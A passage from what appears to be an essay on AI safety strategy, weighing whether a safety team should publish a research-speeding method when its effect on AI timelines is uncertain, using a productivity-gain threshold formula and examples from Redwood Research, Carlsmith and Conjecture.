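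The forecast assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, so going from 1.04 to 2 takes nearly two years, and going from 2 to 4 takes another eight months. The choice between existing measurements can therefore shift this part of the forecast by more than two and a half years. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that better evidence would be hard to collect but could settle a real disagreement. Its author would expect advanced AI much sooner if the true gain were well above the author's estimate, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the gain were well below their own estimates.

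### When even the sign is uncertain

The team may still not know whether an earlier threshold is good or bad. It can start by assuming that it's bad and checking whether publishing is worthwhile anyway. By the earlier calculation, it is if the method makes other safety researchers just under 3% more productive. The lead multiplies both the time they gain and the time they lose, so it cancels, and for any productivity gain g the condition is

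**g > s × w**

With both inputs at the top of their ranges, s × w is 12.5%. A team confident that its method speeds up safety research by 15% could therefore publish without settling the lead or the sign, if it values all days equally and cares mainly about research. If days near the threshold are worth ten times as much, the 12.5% becomes 125%, and the sign matters again. Laws and other preparations that don't benefit from the method need separate treatment.

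The expected effect can be nonzero even when its sign is uncertain. In the earlier example of state and transition risk, the harm if all preparation stays on its calendar schedule is about nine times the benefit if none of it does. Expected harm equals expected benefit when the harmful case has about a 10% chance, so a team that considers the two cases equally likely should expect a net increase in risk.

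The team can also look for an option that depends less on the answer. It could share the method with safety researchers who agree to keep it private, which would preserve part of the benefit while giving other developers less help. It could also wait a month to publish while it tests the speed-up, since it can't take back a published method, though safety researchers would lose a month of using the method.

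Carlsmith faced a similar uncertainty when he decided to join Anthropic. He thought the company was probably good for the world but was less sure than he wanted to be. He treated the effect of his own work there as a separate question, and wrote down in advance some of the reasons that would make him leave. Conjecture doesn't accept merely plausible arguments for advancing capabilities, so it would demand more from anyone whose work does so. A team that agrees with Conjecture could require its method to make safety research at least 12.5% more productive, the top of the ranges. A team that gives possible harms and benefits equal weight could use about 1.5%, the average of s × w across the ranges.
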